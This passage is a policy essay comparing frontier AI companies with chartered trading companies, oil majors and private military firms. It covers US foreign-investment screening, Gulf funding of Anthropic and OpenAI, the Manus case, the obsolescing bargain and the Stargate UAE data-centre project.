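### How the United States screens foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal departments, chaired by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. Its procedure is roughly as follows:

1. CFIUS asks whether the deal could give a foreigner control of a US business. Control means the power to decide important matters, such as whether to sell the company, even if the investor never uses it. There is no minimum percentage, but a purely passive holding of up to 10 percent of the votes is exempt.
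2. If the deal gives no control, CFIUS can still review it when the business handles critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investor must also gain a board seat or observer, access to non-public technical information, or a role in important decisions beyond voting its shares.
3. Most filings are voluntary. A state-controlled investor must file if it acquires at least 25 percent of the votes in a sensitive business. An investor who gains control or one of the rights in step 2 must also file if it would need an export licence to receive the company's technology. CFIUS can review unreported deals as well, even after they close.
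4. After a full filing, CFIUS has 45 days for a review and another 45 for an investigation. It may approve the deal or negotiate a mitigation agreement, a binding contract that might, for example, keep the investor's staff away from research.
5. If CFIUS still sees a serious risk, it can refer the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal or order the investor to sell.

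Courts cannot review the president's findings, but the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2014 that the companies must get a chance to respond to the unclassified evidence.

U.S. presidents rarely block foreign investments, but in 2018 Trump stopped Broadcom, a chipmaker then legally based in Singapore, from buying the American chipmaker Qualcomm. Broadcom moved its legal home to the United States weeks later, and it can now lend Anthropic billions of dollars as an American company.

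Suppose a Gulf state fund pays $50 billion for 5 percent of an American frontier developer worth $1 trillion. The fund might get only the shares, or it might also get a board observer and regular technical briefings.

| Question | Shares only | Shares, observer and briefings |
|---|---|---|
| Does the fund control the company? | No | No |
| Is the company a sensitive business? | Yes, by assumption | Yes, by assumption |
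| Does the fund gain one of the rights in step 2? | No | Yes, two of them |
| Can CFIUS review the deal? | No | Yes |
| Must the fund file in advance? | No | Only if it would need an export licence to receive the technology |
| Likely result | The purchase goes ahead | CFIUS asks the fund to give up the extra rights, or opposes the deal |

The fund pays the same amount and earns the same return in both versions. But in the second version, the fund also learns how the company trains its models, and it keeps that knowledge even if the president later makes it sell the shares.

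Cases have followed this logic fairly closely. When CFIUS examined an investment by the Emirati company G42 in Cerebras, an American maker of AI chips, the two companies changed the deal so that G42 would get only non-voting shares. CFIUS cleared the revised deal in March 2025. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the US government had made a Saudi-backed fund sell its stake in Rain, another AI chip start-up. CFIUS keeps its files confidential, so outsiders usually don't know which deals it has examined or why.

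CFIUS looks mostly at the rights an investor gets. A fund that holds only shares may still influence a company that hopes to raise another $50 billion from it next year, and CFIUS has no test for that kind of influence.

### Investment in Chinese AI, and the Manus case

The United States also restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have barred Americans from most private investments in Chinese developers of models that took more than 10^25 operations to train. If training took more than 10^23 operations, investors must at least notify the Treasury. Stricter limits apply to models for military use or mass surveillance. The rules exempt publicly traded shares, so Americans can still buy stock in Alibaba.

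By a common estimate, training a model takes six operations per active parameter for each training token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. On this test alone, Americans could have invested in its developer as long as they told the Treasury. Congress wrote restrictions of this kind into law in December 2025 and instructed the Treasury to extend them.

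China reviews foreign purchases of its AI companies too. The AI agent company Manus began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, had invested in it that spring, and the US Treasury reportedly asked whether the new rules covered the deal. In December Meta agreed to buy Manus for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry announced an investigation in January 2026, and in March the Financial Times reported that officials had barred two of the founders from leaving the country. In April China's planning commission prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

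Manus had formally left China, but the Chinese government still had power over its founders when they were in the country. A company that moves abroad to escape its home state has to move its people as well, and probably their families. The review also came late. An order to undo a purchase can return the shares, but Meta's engineers would still know what they had learned about the product in the meantime.

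### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Anthropic used to be more reluctant than its competitors to take money from the Gulf. According to The American Bazaar, CNBC had reported that the company turned down Saudi investment on national security grounds. WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* quotes a July 2025 message in which Dario Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar after all.

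Amodei estimated that the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest and thought it would be substantially harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He wanted a "purely financial" investment. He thought the real danger was giving authoritarian governments data centres and chips, which they could use to gain military dominance. Anthropic had tried and failed to get large Gulf data centres banned for everyone. Amodei saw no contradiction in supporting a ban and then reluctantly taking some of the money once competitors were taking it.

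He admitted that the investment would probably enrich dictators. He also expected the implicit promise of future funding to give investors some "soft power", and he worried that investors might offer the largest sums only in return for concessions on other matters. He wrote that Anthropic should see how much it could raise without concessions, and "then hold firm if they ask".

Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* took the memo as a sign that even companies with a reputation for ethics were giving up their principles to pay for infrastructure. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasted the memo with Amodei's earlier argument that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

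The charge of hypocrisy is fairly weak, because supporting a rule for everyone doesn't oblige a company to follow it alone. But Amodei's defence is flawed because it rejects the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from Anthropic's success, and few critics hold a principle that strict. They can instead object to autocracies owning part of a technology that Amodei himself thinks could decide who has military power.

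Returns on Anthropic shares could make Gulf dictators somewhat richer but hardly more powerful. GIC's stake in the company more than tripled in value, for a gain of about $10 billion. The same gain would be about 2 percent of the assets of Qatar's state fund.

Anthropic should find it easier to refuse investors' conditions now than in 2025. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, and Zinner reports that it expects to keep about $117 billion more from its November share sales. Together that is about three and a half times the $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year from 30 September. But its long-term commitments total roughly $900 billion. If revenue disappoints, Anthropic will need investors again, and a promise to refuse their conditions will be harder to keep.

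Sam Altman has shown less unease. In May 2025 he praised the Trump administration's AI chip agreement with the United Arab Emirates and called its critics naive.

### Documented and feared influence

No public evidence shows that a Gulf fund has changed what an American developer trains or releases, though a developer that complied before being asked would leave no record. But Anthropic changed its rule about whose money to accept because it hoped for Gulf investment, before any Gulf fund had joined its funding rounds.

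SoftBank offers the clearest example of a foreign investor using its leverage. Its 2025 agreement allowed a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI to shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not convert to a more ordinary for-profit structure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the conversion in October, but it had wanted to convert anyway, so the condition may mostly have affected the timing. SoftBank's aim was commercial, and nothing suggests that the Japanese government was behind the condition.

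American companies can also influence Gulf companies. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. G42 wanted American chips more than Microsoft wanted an Emirati partner, which probably explains these terms better than the size of the investment does.

Employees are a better-documented risk for technology theft than shareholders. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. Ding was a Chinese citizen, but nationality is a poor test of loyalty in an industry that recruits worldwide. The June order against Anthropic shut out every foreign employee, though nearly all of them were presumably loyal.

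Foreign customers can give a company a reason to oppose its own government. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for chip sales to China for much of 2025, before Trump approved sales of the H200 there. Anthropic has less to lose in China because it already turns away Chinese-owned companies. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic still warns investors in its S-1 that new American rules could stop it from serving other customers with links to China.

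## What do the chartered trading companies show?

Historians call the Dutch and English East India Companies company-states because they were chartered companies that held powers of government, such as making war and treaties. Investors in them owned a share of those powers, whereas buying shares in an AI company gives an investor, foreign or American, no power of government. The English company went on to rule much of India, and writers who fear that AI companies are becoming sovereign often cite it.

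### What the charters granted

The States General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces, chartered the Dutch East India Company in 1602. The charter gave the company a monopoly on Dutch trade east of the Cape of Good Hope and allowed it to build forts, hire soldiers, appoint judges and sign treaties with Asian rulers.

The English company got its powers in stages, which *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) traces through the company's records. The charter of 1600 let it license trade with the East Indies and make laws that did not conflict with England's. From 1661 it could raise its own forces and make war and peace with non-Christians. It gained sovereignty over Bombay in 1669 and the right to mint money in 1677.

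Rulers gave away so much because they could neither pay for an Asian empire nor supervise one. The voyage took about five months each way, so a governor who asked London for instructions waited about ten months for an answer, long enough for a war to start and end. Investors paid for the ships and forts, and the monopoly let them earn their money back. A fort protected every trader nearby, so without the monopoly, outsiders who had paid nothing towards the forts could have undersold the company.

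Thomas Sandys, one such outsider, argued in court in 1683 that the monopoly was void. The company replied that it, not the Crown, maintained the forts and diplomacy that made the trade possible. The company won, but the court based the company's rights on the king's power over trade, war and peace.

The English company's shareholders met every quarter in London and elected 24 directors, who met three times a week. The Dutch company had six regional chambers that sent delegates to a central board, the Gentlemen Seventeen, and its shareholders had much less say. Neither board could closely control its men in Asia. The English directors told Warren Hastings, their governor-general, to stay out of disputes among the "Country Powers" (the Indian states). In 1784 Hastings justified interfering in Delhi by arguing that the Mughal emperor's rule was too fragile to count as a Country Power.

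### From Bengal's taxes to the Crown's takeover

In 1756 the nawab (ruler) of Bengal attacked the East India Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive recaptured it and beat the nawab at Plassey in June 1757. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, whose troops the company had also defeated, gave it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. He had to dismiss his own tax officials and install the company's traders, which the historian William Dalrymple calls an "involuntary privatisation" in *The East India Company*, an essay reposted by Transcend Media Service. From then on the company could buy Indian goods with Indian taxes instead of silver shipped from England.

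Famine struck Bengal in 1769–70, and the company raised taxes while people starved. At least a million died, and perhaps as many as ten million, according to the columnist Gautam Mukunda in The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*. The company kept expanding. In DT Next's *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*, Dalrymple puts its army at about 200,000 men in 1803, while Mukunda puts it at 260,000. Both say it was about twice the size of Britain's army.

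The British state took control in steps:

- **1773.** The company had run out of money, and Parliament lent it £1.4 million. In return Parliament created the post of governor-general and gained some oversight of the company's rule.
- **1784.** Parliament placed six commissioners over the directors and forbade the company to pursue conquests in India.
- **1813.** Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India but let it keep its monopoly on tea and trade with China.
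- **1833.** Parliament made the company stop trading altogether. It went on governing India, and its shareholders received a guaranteed dividend of 10.5 percent out of Indian taxes.
- **1858.** After the Indian rebellion of the previous year, the Crown took over the company's territory and army. The company itself closed in 1874.

The ban on conquest did little to restrain the company, which fought the southern Indian state of Mysore in 1789–92 and 1798–99 and took much of its territory.

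The takeover came 85 years after the first act, partly because many people in Parliament profited from the delay. Dalrymple says that about 40 percent of members of Parliament owned company stock, while Mukunda says that nearly a quarter of the House of Commons held its stock or drew its pay in the 1770s. Even the lower share would be a serious conflict of interest. The government also had a financial interest, because in the late 1760s the company agreed to pay it £400,000 a year and in return the state let the company keep Bengal's revenue. When the House of Commons impeached Hastings for his conduct in India, the trial lasted seven years and the Lords acquitted him.

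The Dutch company ended much faster. It lost ships and cargoes in the war with Britain of 1780–84 and afterwards depended on public loans. French troops invaded the Netherlands in 1795, and the revolutionary government that followed replaced the company's directors and let its charter lapse at the end of 1799. The Dutch state inherited its colonies, along with debts of more than 100 million guilders. By the time the state took over, the Dutch company was bankrupt and its political protectors had fallen from power, whereas the English company lost its independence while its empire was still growing.

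### Why company-states rose and fell

Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman argue in *Outsourcing Empire* (2020) that company-states gave rulers a share of Asian trade that they lacked the means to seize themselves. A company with a monopoly could pay for its own protection, and it could defer to strong Asian rulers while bullying weak ones. The model did worse in the Atlantic, where the companies faced competition from private traders and were drawn into European wars. Most of the companies that tried it there were short-lived, so the English East India Company, the most successful case, is not typical.

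According to the Independent Institute's review of the book, company-states had to balance power against profit. The English company lost this balance after 1750, when it armed itself against France and Indian states. This was so expensive that it asked Parliament for money, and Parliament demanded oversight in return. Around the same time, British thinkers began to separate government and business more sharply, which made a trading company with an army look improper.

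Philip Stern (2011), who coined the term "company-state", argues in *The Company-State* that the East India Company was a kind of government from the beginning, much like the towns, guilds and universities that also governed people under charters, rather than a trader that later became a ruler. In 1687 it gave Madras a mayor and twelve aldermen, and its officials there decided who could carry an umbrella. Peers (2012), reviewing the book, concludes that the Battle of Plassey was less of a break than historians had thought. On this account, the British state changed at least as much as the company did. Parliament grew stronger after the revolution of 1688 and increasingly clashed with a company that governed itself.

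Phillips and Sharman thus see a useful arrangement that became too expensive, while Stern sees a normal form of government from before national states pushed out their competitors. Stern also finds more continuity afterwards, and his later book, *Empire, Incorporated*, follows hundreds of corporations up to the late 20th century. According to Raianu (2025), in *Philip Stern, Empire, Incorporated*, Stern argues that nobody ever settled whether a corporation extends sovereign power, limits it or has its own.

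Srivastava adds a further cause, based on the records of 16,740 company meetings. After the conquest of Bengal, the directors began to claim their powers as their own right instead of as a grant from the Crown, which alarmed Parliament. Clive's statement to Parliament in 1769 that the company was sovereign over a country larger than France and Spain combined supports this account. The directors' wording is weaker evidence. Srivastava points out that they had claimed "rights, privileges, and inheritances" in 1698 but only "rights" in 1772. Yet in a petition of the early 1780s, which Srivastava also quotes, they went back to "rights and privileges". Parliament imposed its first real controls when the company needed a loan, which fits Phillips and Sharman's explanation better.

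### The comparison with AI companies

Dalrymple argued in August 2026 that large technology companies are taking on the attributes of states and are in many ways as powerful as the East India Company was at its height. His best evidence is that these companies control bottlenecks. SpaceX, for example, launched about three-quarters of everything put into orbit in 2025. He also notes that Nvidia's market value roughly equals Germany's gross domestic product. This comparison is misleading because market value reflects all the profits investors expect a company to make in future, while gross domestic product counts one year's output.

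Mukunda applies the comparison specifically to AI companies and notes that executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind joined the leaders of seven major powers at a recent summit. Singh and Reuel cite the company as an early case of a private actor with state-like powers. Atal and colleagues, in the forum on technology founders, liken the founders' ambitions to those of company-states.

Stern is much more sceptical. In *The English East India Company and the Modern Corporation* (2016), he wrote that people had stretched the connections between the company and the present "almost to the point of breaking". The Economist (2011) compared the company, which owed its start to a government's favour, with modern state-backed businesses.

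| Attribute | English East India Company | Frontier developers in 2026 | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal grant | A charter with powers of government | Ordinary incorporation, open to anyone | No |
| Armed force | 200,000 soldiers or more | None, though they sell software to armies | No |
| Territory | Much of India | Data centres on land that states govern | No |
| Taxation | Bengal's taxes from 1765 | Prices that customers can refuse to pay | No |
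| Monopoly | Protected by law until 1813, or 1833 for China | Several close competitors | Not so far |
| Distance from the home government | Ten months for a letter and its answer | None, but officials know little about unreleased models | Partly |
| State rescue | A £1.4 million loan in 1773 | None so far | Possibly in future |

Dalrymple concedes that technology companies have neither standing armies nor conquered territory. These are large concessions, because its army and taxes made the East India Company a ruler and not just a very rich business. The army let it take Bengal's revenue by force, and that revenue paid for more soldiers. OpenAI has no comparable way to rule its customers.

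OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general is probably the closest thing to a charter at a frontier developer. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), the agreement lets the company's nonprofit parent appoint the whole board, under the attorney general's oversight. But it restricts OpenAI and grants it no powers over anyone else.

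BloombergQuint's *Tales Of Trade* calls monopoly the major difference between the East India Company and a modern corporation. Mukunda agrees that no company monopolises AI yet but thinks the developers' valuations only make sense if one eventually does. That goes too far, since several companies can be very profitable if the market is big enough, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google are in cloud computing. A monopoly won in the market also lasts only until competitors catch up, whereas the East India Company could have the navy stop its competitors.

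Distance made ministers in London slow to learn what was happening in Bengal, and it made their orders slow to arrive there. The US government has something like the first problem, because it may not know what a developer's unreleased models can do. But it doesn't have the second, since the June order against Anthropic took effect overnight.

The East India Company never used its soldiers against Parliament, although it had far more of them than Britain did. The soldiers were in India, while the directors lived in London within reach of the courts. Frontier developers are even more exposed to their home state, because most of their computers are there too. The comparison is more worrying for host states. The company overthrew the ruler of Bengal, where it had started as a licensed foreign trader. AI companies cannot do that, but a government that runs its public services on a foreign company's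 systems also depends on that company's goodwill.

The rescue of 1773 may be the most useful precedent. Parliament had argued for years over who owned Bengal, and it got real concessions only when the company needed cash. Frontier developers have promised to spend enormous sums on computing, and some could need help if revenue falls short. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose that the US government take over the two companies if investors abandon them.

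But a rescue also gives the government a reason to protect the company. To help the East India Company repay its loan, Parliament let it ship its unsold tea directly to America, where it undercut local merchants. Colonists threw the tea into Boston harbour that December. Americans had been resisting British taxes since 1765, so Dalrymple exaggerates when he says that this law cost Britain thirteen colonies. Still, the law was a poor policy, and Parliament might not have adopted it if it had not been trying to save the company.

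The East India Company's history supports the claim that states can delegate more power than they can supervise. It is weaker evidence that they can only take that power back slowly, since the Dutch state did so in about five years and China brought its technology companies under control in less than one. Britain was slow partly because its politicians held shares in the company and partly because it had no administration of its own in India. The second reason could matter for AI, since a government that relies on a company's engineers may have nobody to replace them.

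In 1858 the Crown avoided this problem by taking over the company's soldiers and officials along with its territory. Even so, thousands of the company's European soldiers chose discharge over serving the Crown. A government that seized a frontier developer could control its chips and model weights within a day, but the engineers could resign and join a competitor.

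## What do the struggles between states and oil companies show?

Oil companies are a closer precedent for AI companies than the East India Company is. They ruled no territory and had no armies, so they had to bargain with governments that did. For decades they usually prevailed over the states whose oil they pumped, but in the 1970s they lost most of what they owned in those states.

### From concessions to nationalisation

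The Middle Eastern oil industry began with concessions, contracts that gave a foreign company the sole right to look for oil over a huge area. In 1901 the shah of Persia (now Iran) granted the British investor William Knox D'Arcy a 60-year concession over most of the country for £20,000 in cash, £20,000 in shares and 16 percent of the profits. Nobody knew then whether the oil was there, which helps explain terms that look absurd now. D'Arcy's backers nearly gave up before they struck oil in 1908.

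The oil companies' home governments were involved early. In 1914 the British government bought a majority stake in the company that had taken over D'Arcy's concession, later called Anglo-Iranian and then BP, to secure fuel for its navy. The US State and Commerce departments helped American companies find oil in Latin America, while the British Foreign Office kept those companies out of Turkey, Iran and Iraq, according to American Heritage. American companies didn't get a share of Iraq's oil until 1928. In 1933 Standard Oil of California won the Saudi concession that became Aramco.

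By the 1950s seven companies dominated the oil trade outside North America and the communist countries. Under their later names they were Exxon, Mobil, Chevron, Texaco, Gulf, BP and Shell. They shared ownership of fields in several countries, so if one government asked for too much, they could pump more somewhere else. They also owned many of the tankers and refineries, so a government that seized its oilfields might have nobody to sell to.

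In 1951, Iran's parliament nationalised the property of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which had been paying more in tax to the British government than in royalties to Iran. Mohammad Mossadegh, who had led the campaign for nationalisation, became prime minister. Anglo-Iranian withdrew its staff, the other large oil companies refused to handle Iranian oil, and Britain threatened buyers with lawsuits. Iran's output fell from over 600,000 barrels a day in 1950 to about 20,000 in 1952.

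Mossadegh stayed in power despite the boycott until August 1953, when American and British intelligence services helped to overthrow him. The next government let a group of foreign companies run the fields in return for half the profits. Anglo-Iranian got only 40 percent of the new venture, and American companies got another 40. Washington had to press the American majors to join because they already had plenty of oil elsewhere. The companies had made the boycott work, but two governments had to step in to reverse the nationalisation in practice, and they divided the new venture partly to suit their own interests.

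Libya had more success in 1970 because it dealt with a weaker company. Occidental, an American newcomer, had briefly become the largest producer in Libya but had almost no other foreign oil. Anthony Sampson, a journalist who wrote a history of the seven companies, notes that Exxon knew Occidental was far more vulnerable to pressure than the majors. When Muammar Gaddafi's government ordered Occidental to cut production, the company asked Exxon for replacement oil at close to cost. Exxon declined, and Occidental gave in.

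Other companies soon had to follow. McFarland (2012), reviewing a volume of US diplomatic documents, reports that Libya first demanded an increase in the official price from $2.21 to $2.65 a barrel, and that its share of profits rose from 50 to 55 percent. The sums were small, but other oil-producing countries saw that the companies could lose. Demand had caught up with supply, so the companies could no longer punish one country by pumping more in another.

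The US government did little to stop this. It feared that producers would nationalise the fields if the companies held firm, and the State Department urged the companies to be flexible. The United States also imported little oil, so Europe and Japan would pay most of the cost. In 1971 the companies accepted further increases in agreements signed in Tehran and Tripoli.

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Gulf members of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, stopped negotiating with oil companies and set the price themselves. Arab producers separately cut output, and Saudi Arabia stopped shipments to the United States. The price of oil rose from around $3 to nearly $12 a barrel, according to ADST, an archive of interviews with American diplomats. Aramco, which American companies still mostly owned, carried out the Saudi embargo against its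 home state, the United States.

The companies still decided who went short. Arab producers had also embargoed the Netherlands, so the companies trebled its deliveries from Nigeria and doubled those from Iran. Sampson reports that the Dutch suffered no more than anyone else. His figures come from Shell, which had an interest in looking helpful, but a Harvard professor who studied the episode agreed that the companies had frustrated the embargo. When Edward Heath, the British prime minister, demanded full supplies for Britain, BP and Shell refused, although his government owned about half of BP. BP's chairman reportedly asked for the order in writing, and Heath never gave one. Like Musk over Crimea, the companies refused a request, not a legal command.

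Saudi Arabia avoided a confrontation like Iran's by buying Aramco in stages. It acquired 25 percent in 1973, raised its stake to 60 percent in 1974 and owned the whole company by 1980. The American companies continued to run the fields and buy much of the oil. According to McFarland, the US government intervened in such purchases only to make sure that the companies received adequate compensation.

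### The obsolescing bargain

The American economist Raymond Vernon offered an explanation for this shift in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A company is in its strongest bargaining position before it invests, because it can still go elsewhere. Once it has spent the money, the host government can demand better terms, because the company can't move an oilfield. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain.

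Suppose an oilfield costs 100 to develop, earns 30 a year and costs 5 a year to run. The company will invest only if it expects to keep 10 a year. Before the company invests, the host state can therefore demand at most 30 − 5 − 10 = 15 a year.

After the company has spent the 100, it cannot get the money back by leaving. It will stay as long as the field covers its running costs, so the host can take up to 30 − 5 = 25. The company may threaten to stop, but the host can hire people to run the field and keep the 25.

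Now suppose the field earns nothing without new technology each year that only this company has, and that the running costs of 5 include supplying it. If the host still tries to take 25, the company can stop work at no loss, leaving the host with nothing. They have to agree on how to divide the 25, and an even split gives each 12.5. The company gets more than the 10 it needed, so the investment was worth making.

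The result depends on what the host state could do without the company. If the field could earn 15 a year with older technology, the host could make 10 alone, and the two sides would have only the remaining 15 to divide.

| Situation | Host's income without the company | Host takes | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the investment | 0 | At most 15 | At least 10 |
| After it, if the host can run the field | 25 | Up to 25 | As little as 0 |
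| After it, if the field needs the company's new technology | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| After it, if older technology works half as well | 10 | 17.5 | 7.5 |

In the last case the company would not have invested, because 7.5 is less than 10. A host that is too capable of managing alone can therefore harm itself, unless it can convince investors that it won't use this advantage.

Iran had oilfields and workers in 1951, but it earned almost nothing from its oil because it lacked tankers and buyers. Saudi Arabia could sell its oil in the 1970s but still wanted American engineers, which may be why it kept paying the oil companies to run the fields.

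### When the bargain decays

Vernon's theory fits oil and mining in the 1970s much better than it fits most other industries. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) reviews the research. Stephen Kobrin found in 1987 that the bargain generally did not decay in manufacturing, particularly in high technology. A study of India from 1973 to 1985 found that companies with more advanced technology were better at keeping their terms over time. In Mexico, foreign carmakers grew stronger after they arrived because local suppliers and dealers came to depend on them.

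Kobrin measured success by how much of a subsidiary the foreign company still owned. This measure probably makes companies look more successful than they were, since a government can raise taxes without reducing the company's ownership share.

Even oil and mining companies could protect themselves. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, Kennecott got nearly full compensation because it had built alliances at home and abroad, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got nothing. Eden and colleagues also describe how oil companies defeated a Canadian energy programme by moving their rigs out of the country, cancelling investments and getting help from the US government.

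Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) found in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* that governments are more likely to nationalise oil companies when oil prices are high and political institutions are weak. An earlier version of the study, which they summarise on VoxEU, counted 73 oil nationalisations between 1960 and 2002, most of them in the 1970s.

Instead of seizing an oil company when prices are high, a government could agree with it on taxes that rise with the price. But no outside court can make the government keep such an agreement, and in a boom the immediate gain from seizure can outweigh the later loss of an efficient operator. High prices probably don't fully explain the nationalizations of the 1970s, because Britain also withdrew its forces from the Gulf that decade and producers learned from one another's successes. If the same pattern holds for AI, foreign data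 centres are safest from seizure while they make little money.

Eden and colleagues conclude that researchers should keep Vernon's attention to each side's goals, resources and constraints but drop the assumption that the company always loses in the end. They would treat the relationship as a series of bargains over taxes, regulation and many other issues. Their approach is more realistic, but it predicts less than Vernon's theory because it allows either side to gain strength over time.

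### Diplomacy with companies

*Rival States, Rival Firms* (Strange, Stopford and Henley, 1991) argued that diplomacy had become triangular. States still bargain with each other, but they also bargain with companies, and companies bargain with one another. The Tehran agreement was a bargain between states and companies. Exxon's refusal to help Occidental was a failed bargain between companies, and it changed what Libya could get.

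Stopford (2005), in *Revisiting Rival States*, recalled that by the late 1980s governments had moved from suspecting foreign companies to offering them generous incentives. He and Strange thought states now competed mainly for the means of creating wealth and less for territory. States still fight over territory too, as in Ukraine and the Gulf. But competition for investment helps companies in a way Vernon's example leaves out, because a host government that presses one investor for better terms may deter the next.

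### Data centres, chips, models and staff

An AI company's assets differ in how easily a host government could hold on to them.

Of an AI company's assets, data centres are the most like oilfields. Their buildings, cooling systems and power lines cost billions, cannot be moved and stay useful for decades.

Chips are easy to seize but lose their value quickly. Nvidia releases better ones almost every year, and large cloud companies typically write off their servers after five or six years. A host that seized a three-year-old cluster would get a few useful years from it before needing new chips. These new chips correspond to the yearly technology in the worked example, but Nvidia and the US government, which decides on export licences, are better able to threaten to withhold them than the developer that uses the data centre.

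A model is a set of files, so a developer can run it in one country and keep copies in another. A host state that seized a data center wouldn't deprive OpenAI of its model, but the state might get a copy if the weights were stored there.

Staff can usually leave, and they take their knowledge with them. Iran lost most of its foreign oil technicians in 1951. An AI company's engineers could leave just as quickly unless the state stopped them, as China reportedly did with two founders of Manus.

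Vernon wrote about host governments, whereas a home government doesn't have to wait for a company to build something before giving it orders, as Anthropic learned in June 2026. Sunk investment still matters at home, because a developer that relies on enormous American data centres cannot credibly threaten to move abroad. It could send its model weights abroad in a few hours, but that would be an export, which Washington can forbid.

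### Stargate UAE

OpenAI's data-centre project in Abu Dhabi, Stargate UAE, reverses much of the obsolescing bargain. Its first phase is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster, of which 200 megawatts were due to start running in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The Emirati company G42 is building the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI to operate new AI cluster in Abu Dhabi's Stargate UAE project* reports. G42's controlling owner is the country's national security adviser, so a company tied to the host state is building the asset that a foreign company would normally risk losing.

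The United States got a lot in return for its chips. The Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the Emirates would pay for American AI infrastructure at least as large and powerful as their own, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. That money will be tied up in the United States, where the American government could use it as leverage over the Emirates. The terms in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) reserve the computing power of the wider campus in the Emirates for large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

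In July 2026 the United States loosened its control over advanced chips in the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati government and approved companies no longer need licences for them, but everyone else in the country still does. Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026) names G42, its affiliate Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI among the approved companies. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), two approved Emirati AI companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. Oil producers in the 1970s made foreign companies hand over their shares, whereas here the technology's home state is telling a host state's companies to become American.

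Abu Dhabi still has some leverage over OpenAI. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements there with the government, state investors and energy companies, and regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Electricity is another source of leverage. The planned 5-gigawatt campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). A government short of electricity could reasonably ask the campus to use less, and OpenAI would find it hard to object.

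The most immediate danger came from a state outside the bargain. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reports that officials now plan to spread Stargate UAE's later phases across the country and may put some facilities underground or inside mountains. G42 says work is going as planned. A data centre, like a refinery, can't be moved out of range, so a hostile neighbour has a kind of leverage that Vernon's example does not include.

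### Where the analogy fails

The most important difference is that a model, unlike oil, can be copied. When Iran took over Anglo-Iranian's fields, the company lost them. If a host state copied OpenAI's weights, OpenAI would still have its model but would no longer be its only supplier. Compensation, a new contract or a boycott like the one against Iran could not undo the copying.

A copied model falls behind as soon as its maker releases a better one, whereas a barrel of oil seized in 1951 was as good as any other. Open-weight models are also so close behind the leading ones that a host may gain little by stealing the model running in its data centre. In the worked example, open-weight models are the older technology. The better they are, the more the host can make alone and the less the developer can charge for its next model.

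Oil-producing states also had an advantage that states that host AI data centres lack. Oil companies had to drill where the oil was, but AI companies can train models wherever they have chips and cheap power. If Abu Dhabi asks for too much, OpenAI can put its next data centre in Norway, at least until many countries run short of electricity at once.

Oil-producing states also gained power by acting together, which was easier because they sold much the same product. The governments that host AI data centres have not formed an equivalent of OPEC. Even if they did, they could withhold land, money and electricity but not the chips and models, which come mostly from American companies. A closer equivalent of OPEC would be an agreement between the United States and its allies in the chip supply chain, with the host governments as customers.

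## What do private military and spyware companies show?

Private military companies sell combat troops, training or armed guards, whereas the oil companies of the last century left armed force to governments. Spyware companies sell governments the ability to see what is on someone's phone. States once kept both abilities mostly to themselves. If they have kept control of the companies that now sell them, that is some reason to expect that they will keep control of AI companies too.

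### Executive Outcomes

Eeben Barlow, a former South African special forces officer, founded Executive Outcomes in 1989. Angola hired the company in 1993 to fight the rebel movement UNITA, and Sierra Leone hired it in 1995, when rebels were close to the capital. A few hundred of its men, using helicopters, drove the rebels back and retook the main diamond fields within months. Sierra Leone's government ended the contract in January 1997 as part of a peace deal, and soldiers overthrew the president that May.

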